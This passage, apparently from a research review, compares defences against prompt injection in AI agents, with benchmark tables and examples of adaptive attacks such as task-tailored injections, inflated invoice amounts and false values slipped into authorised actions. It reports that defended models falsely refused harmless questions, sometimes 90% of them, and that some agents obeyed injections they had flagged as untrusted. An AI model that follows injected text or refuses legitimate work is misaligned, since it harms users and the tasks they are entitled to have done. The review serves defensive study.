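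Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested what models learn from such examples by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counting how often the model refused each. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, a Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. A Mistral model trained with SecAlign refused 1% and 90%. The models had apparently learned to reject text that comes late in a prompt, where attacks often appear in the training examples. Adding one word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, and accuracy fell by up to 40% on subjects missing from the training examples.

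Some of these refusals may be the training working as intended, since a second question after a first does look a bit like an injection. Li and colleagues also measured refusals of harmless text, not successful attacks. But a model that reacts to position and vocabulary will probably miss an injection that lacks those features. An attacker can avoid those features without knowing the user's task, although knowing it makes it easier to write an injection that looks natural.

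*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on Qwen3-4B in AgentDojo, using fixed injections and six adaptive attacks. RETA, in the last row, is the paper's own defence.

| Defence | ASR, fixed injections | ASR, adaptive attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 61.9% |
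| PromptGuard (detector) | 10.3% | 27.9% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON (second run without the request) | 3.9% | 20.8% | 54.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign (trained model) | 3.5% | 12.5% | 64.9% |
| RETA (trained to check actions against the request) | 2.9% | 2.9% | 60.8% |

The two ASR columns aren't directly comparable. The fixed injections covered 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks covered 40 that the researchers chose because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. PIGuard gave no protection against the adaptive attacks, which succeeded 81 times out of 240 with it and 77 times without it. With Meta-SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, they succeeded only 30 times.

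The detectors barely reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, but they did reduce it when there was one. Under the fixed injections, the agent completed 33.8% of user tasks with PIGuard, compared with 44.5% with no defence. When a detector finds an injection, it discards the whole document, including whatever the user needed from it.

MELON comes closest to depending on the attacker not knowing the task. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent makes the same tool call anyway, the call probably came from something it read rather than from the user. This works only if the malicious action doesn't depend on the user's request, which is a safer assumption for a generic injection than for a tailored one. MELON reduced the number of successful adaptive attacks from 77 to 50, but the agent also completed seven fewer of the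 97 tasks when there was no attack.

The adaptive attackers could watch the agent work on each task while revising their injections, so they could infer much of the request even if they weren't told it. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the detectors' failure comes from task knowledge and how much from repeated attempts.

A newer training method, SecOPD, teaches a model to act as it would have without the injection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Qwen3.6-27B. SecOPD cut the success rate of the paper's strongest adaptive attack from 70% to 30%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 93.8% to 84.5%.

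### Checking actions against the request

An attacker can reword an injection endlessly but can't change what the user asked for. RETA, from June 2026, relies on this fact and trains the agent to write out two checks before each tool call. The agent checks the text it has just read for any attempt to redirect it, then confirms that the planned call follows from the user's request alone.

The training has two stages. In the first, an attacking model writes injections against an undefended agent. It earns a reward for each success and a further reward if the injection uses a new strategy. In the second, the defending model practises on the successful injections. It earns separate rewards for rejecting the attack, finishing the user's task and carrying out the two checks.

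Adaptive attacks against RETA succeeded in only 7 of 240 hijacking attempts on Qwen3-4B, and RETA reduced the number of tasks completed without an attack by just one out of 97. Under adaptive attack, however, the agent completed 55.8% of user tasks, compared with 69.2% for Meta-SecAlign. He et al. found two recurring problems. Sometimes the agent correctly identified the injected request as untrusted but carried it out anyway, and sometimes it refused to use outside information that the user's task required.

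PIPETTE, published by the same team in November 2026, loosens the second check. Text the agent reads may supply information for a goal the user set, but it can't add a new goal. PIPETTE also gives more detailed feedback in training. It rewards each token the model produces that would be more likely if the model had been told to ignore the injection than if it had been told to obey it. This feedback identifies which part of a long response went wrong, which a single score for the whole task doesn't do.

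The table shows PIPETTE's results against two adaptive attacks: TAP (the search method Hofer and colleagues used) and a genetic search, which creates new injections from earlier ones.

| Model and defence | ASR, TAP | ASR, genetic search | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
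| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

PIPETTE did best on every model and lost at most one task in 97. The rival methods' task losses are less certain. Meta-SecAlign lost ten tasks on Llama here but only two in the June study, which used the same model and number of tasks.

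The attacker in these tests started with only its own goal. But it could try about 250 times on the same user task and see the agent's tool calls throughout, so it could work out the request without being told. It was otherwise weak, because a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, following standard instructions that didn't mention PIPETTE. Hofer and colleagues got much better universal injections from GPT-5 than from GPT-5-mini, so a stronger writer might well do better here too. The tests also covered only 40 cases, so each case changes the result by 2.5 percentage points.

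The written checks may not be what makes PIPETTE safe. He et al. trained three versions of Qwen3-4B and attacked each with ChatInject (Chang, Jun and Lee) in 420 cases. The attacks succeeded 194 times against the undefended model. Training on attacks without the written checks reduced that to 15, adding the checks reduced it to 10, and adding the token-by-token feedback reduced it to 6. The checks made a bigger difference to the user's task, which the agent completed 56.9% of the time with them and 45.5% without. They seem to help mainly by letting the agent continue working after it detects an injection.

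*CoER*, from September 2026, gets similar results without any explicit check. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained an attacker and a defender against each other, using the small open model Qwen3.5-9B for both. The defender's reward depends on two outcomes:

| Outcome | Defender's reward |
|---|---|
| Attack fails, user task completed | 1.0 |
| Attack fails, user task not completed | −0.2 |
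| Attack succeeds | −1.0 |

A defender that refuses everything loses a little reward each time, and it gets no reward for finishing the user's task if the attack also succeeds. Each side also trains against older versions of the other, so that the defender doesn't forget how to handle earlier attacks. After training, the researchers ran the attackers against two stronger models and fine-tuned the defender on 5,760 examples in which those models completed the task safely.

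Across 1,187 adaptive cases, each run three times, the attack success rate fell from 41.3% to 0.2%. The agent safely completed 76.2% of tasks, up from 39.6%, and also completed slightly more tasks when there was no attack. This attacker knew something about the task because it saw the start of the user's request and a record of the agent's actions so far. It could also plant several injections during one task and adapt the later ones.

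The 0.2% is probably too optimistic, because the attacker came from the same training process that produced the defender's examples. On AgentLAB, a separate benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, the ASR was 14.1%, down from 37.4% for the untrained model. Without special training, GPT-5.4 resisted Zhang and colleagues' attacker almost as well as CoER did, with 10 successful attacks in 1,187 cases. However, that attacker was trained against a much smaller model, so it may not have been well suited to attacking GPT-5.4.

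### When the injection fits the task

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice. If the invoice contains an instruction to forward a private document, the agent can reject it because forwarding documents has nothing to do with paying a bill. If the supplier has inflated the amount, the attack is harder to detect, because the user asked for a payment and the agent relies on the invoice for the amount.

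A stricter check doesn't solve this. An agent that refuses to take an amount from an invoice can't pay invoices, and RETA sometimes failed at the user's task for similar reasons. PIPETTE's looser rule lets the agent use the amount, but it also allows a false one, because a false amount is information and not a new goal. To catch it, the agent would need another source for the correct amount, such as the original order.

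Some injections disguise an unrelated action as part of the user's task, while others change a detail of the action the user wanted. Training seems to help a lot against the first kind. A genetic search succeeded in 20 of 40 cases against a version of RETA trained only on fixed injections, in 7 against a version trained on the attacking model's more varied injections, and in 3 against the complete method.

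Variety appears to matter more than the number of successful attacks in the training set. He and colleagues compared two existing methods for generating attacks, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. Yet reinforcement learning on PISmith's injections left the model with a worst-case attack success rate of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for RL-Hammer's. The researchers think PISmith kept reusing a few strategies. PIPETTE rewards its attacker for finding new ones, and training on its injections lowered the worst-case rate to 20%. One of the strategies it found presents the attacker's goal as a routine work item, so the defender gets some practice with injections that resemble ordinary work.

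PIPETTE's attacker wrote its training injections without seeing the user's request, so it could make them resemble work in general but couldn't tailor them to that user's task. RETA's attacker saw the request, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to tell whether this produced better training injections.

We can infer very little about altered details from these results. In all three studies, the attacker wanted the agent to do something separate from the user's task, such as sending money to a different account. None of them tested the task tampering in *Beyond Instruction Override*, where the agent does what the user asked but gets a detail wrong. An agent trained to ignore unrelated goals may still rely on a false refund rule. There is reason to expect this, because the false answers that Geng and colleagues planted often worked even against defences that stopped injected instructions.

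### Limiting what the agent can do

In a 2026 statement on its website, OpenAI argued for designing agents so that misleading one does little damage. The simplest way is to take away tools. With AgentDojo's tool filter, before reading any outside text, the model chooses the tools that the user's request needs, and the agent can't use the others. An agent that only needs to summarise an inbox then can't send an email, however persuasive the injection is.

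Debenedetti and colleagues found that the filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. But in 17% of their test cases, the tools for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. For example, an agent that needs a payment tool to pay a bill can also use it to send money to an attacker. The filter also works badly when the agent has to read something, such as a to-do list, before it can know which tools it needs.

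The test attacker used the same standard wording for every task. Knowing the task would have shown the attacker which tools the agent had, though it wouldn't have added any. An attacker with several possible goals could then have chosen one that those tools could achieve, but one with a single fixed goal would still have had to wait for a suitable task.

CaMeL, a later design by Debenedetti and others, also limits how the agent uses its tools. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second model extracts information from outside text but can't call any tools. An injection can therefore mislead the second model but can't add a step to the program. In He and colleagues' tests with fixed injections on Qwen3-4B, the attack success rate against CaMeL was 1.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 57.7% of tasks with CaMeL and 61.9%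 with no defence. CaMeL does worst on tasks where the right steps depend on what the agent finds along the way.

Websites are harder to protect in this way because the agent has to look at the page to use it, and the page mixes the owner's buttons and menus with other people's comments. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, July 2026) proposes replacing everything the site's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews, forum posts and adverts, with labelled boxes. To find out what is in a box, the agent sends a question to a separate model. The agent specifies whether the answer should be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list, so an attacker can't fit an instruction into it.

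The researchers assume that the attacker controls everything inside the boxes and can make the separate model return any answer of the permitted type. This assumption favours the attacker so heavily that also knowing the user's task makes it no easier to give the agent new instructions. The researchers tried strengthened versions of the attacks from *WASP*, and none succeeded.

The agents completed about as many tasks as before on ten purpose-built websites, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the usual cost. On GitLab they could no longer complete some tasks that required reading free text, such as explaining what feature somebody had requested. They could complete these if the user approved the text before the agent read it, but a busy user may approve it without checking.

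All of this depends on covering the right parts of the page. For the main tests, the researchers labelled these parts by hand. They also had a language model work out the labels from the page's structure, and it missed no type of untrusted content on Reddit and relatively few on Booking.com and GitLab. When Seip and colleagues tried this automatic labelling on 115 captured web pages, it did much worse and failed to cover 37% to 44% of the free text that outsiders could have written, depending on the model. They used a broader definition of untrusted content and counted individual items instead of types, which may explain part of the difference.

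### False values inside an authorised action

Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an agent's tools or covering up text doesn't stop an attacker from supplying a false answer of the right type. For example, if the agent has to find the most urgent issue in a software project, an attacker might get the separate model to report the wrong one. The agent would then follow its plan but act on the wrong issue. They limit the damage from fake reviews by having the separate model read each review in isolation, so that one hostile review can't change how the model reads the others. An attacker would have to control a large share of the reviews to change the overall verdict.

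Knowing the task could still help an attacker here, because what the agent is looking for determines which false answer would be useful. But as with the inflated invoice, the attacker may only need to predict the decision, which they can do without reading the request.

SA-CUA, a design by Seip and colleagues for agents that operate a whole computer, is meant to stop the agent from acting on false values. It hides the entire screen by default and reveals only what its rules identify as trustworthy. A separate model can read the hidden parts, but the main model can't see or act on what it finds until the system has checked it against an independent source, such as the user's request, the user's contacts or a public registry of software packages. The part of the system that works out the expected value never sees the value on the screen, so an attacker can't use that value to manipulate it.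 The attacker can make the check fail but shouldn't be able to get a false value accepted.

The researchers compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for computer use that writes its whole plan before it sees the screen. These are the results with Qwen3.8-27B as the main model:

| Test | ASR, unprotected agent | Tasks completed, unprotected agent | Tasks completed, CaMeL-CUA | Tasks completed, SA-CUA |
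|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks adapted from *WASP* | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| Attacks adapted from *RedTeamCUA* | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| False values | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| OSWorld tasks, no attack | None | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Website tasks, no attack | None | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

No attack succeeded against either protected design, with this model or with GPT-5.6 Luna. The most relevant test here is the false-value test, which had 78 cases in which the attacker replaced something the user's task needed with a false version of the same type, such as the address of a sender easily mistaken for a colleague. CaMeL-CUA's perfect record on this test means little because it failed to complete 81% of the tasks, and an agent that gets stuck can't do much harm. SA-CUA, however, completed almost as many tasks as the unprotected agent.

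The researchers knew the user's task when they wrote these injections, so the attacker effectively knew it too. But the attacker didn't revise injections that failed, so the test was not very demanding. The zeros are encouraging mainly because the design gives a reason to expect them.

SA-CUA's drawbacks are much clearer in the tests without an attack, where it completed roughly half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. It also covered up more than half of the trustworthy items on web pages and used about four times as many tokens, even with caching. Many of the failures came from tasks that depend on information no other source can confirm. For example, if a user wants to buy a second-hand laptop in good condition, the seller's description may be the only evidence of its condition.

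SA-CUA also completed fewer tasks when the request left out the values it needed, because it had nothing to check them against. It has a step that sends such requests back to the user for more detail. CaMeL-CUA's few successes also came mostly from specific requests.

Some gaps remain even when the check works. SA-CUA treats GitHub as a reliable source for certain values, although anyone can publish there. It also doesn't protect secrets, so the agent could still reveal confidential information in a public post. If a request only sets limits, such as a maximum price, an attacker who knows the limits could presumably choose any value within them.

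Ordinary safeguards don't reliably catch false values either. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their harder attacks on Claude with Anthropic's default protections switched on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, but Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times sending a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague.

### Keeping the task secret

If knowing the task helps an attacker, users and developers could try to hide it. One experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this might achieve. Their attacker had up to three injections per task against an undefended Qwen3.5-9B, and succeeded in 38.8% of 1,187 cases. When the researchers hid both the attacker's own earlier attempts and the record of the agent's work, which includes the start of the user's request, the success rate fell to 29.6%, about three quarters of what it had been.

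Secrecy alone would probably achieve less than that, because the experiment also took away the attacker's feedback. The attacker had also trained with all this information, and might have done better if it had trained without it. But secrecy could do more against less skilled attackers, since the weaker injection writer that Hofer and colleagues tested gained far more from knowing the task.

A task is also hard to keep secret while an agent is working on it. A website's operator can see which pages the agent opens and what it types into the search box, and suppliers and colleagues can often predict the task anyway.

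Trying too hard to hide the task could make the agent less safe. A vague request reveals less to an attacker, but it also leaves more for outside content to decide and gives SA-CUA less to check against. RETA and PIPETTE also need the full request, because they compare every action with it. These defences can work even if an attacker reads the request, as long as the attacker doesn't change it.

For defences that trust the user's request, the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found are a more serious problem than a leaked request would be. Such a defence would treat the instruction that a company hid in the button as something the user wanted.
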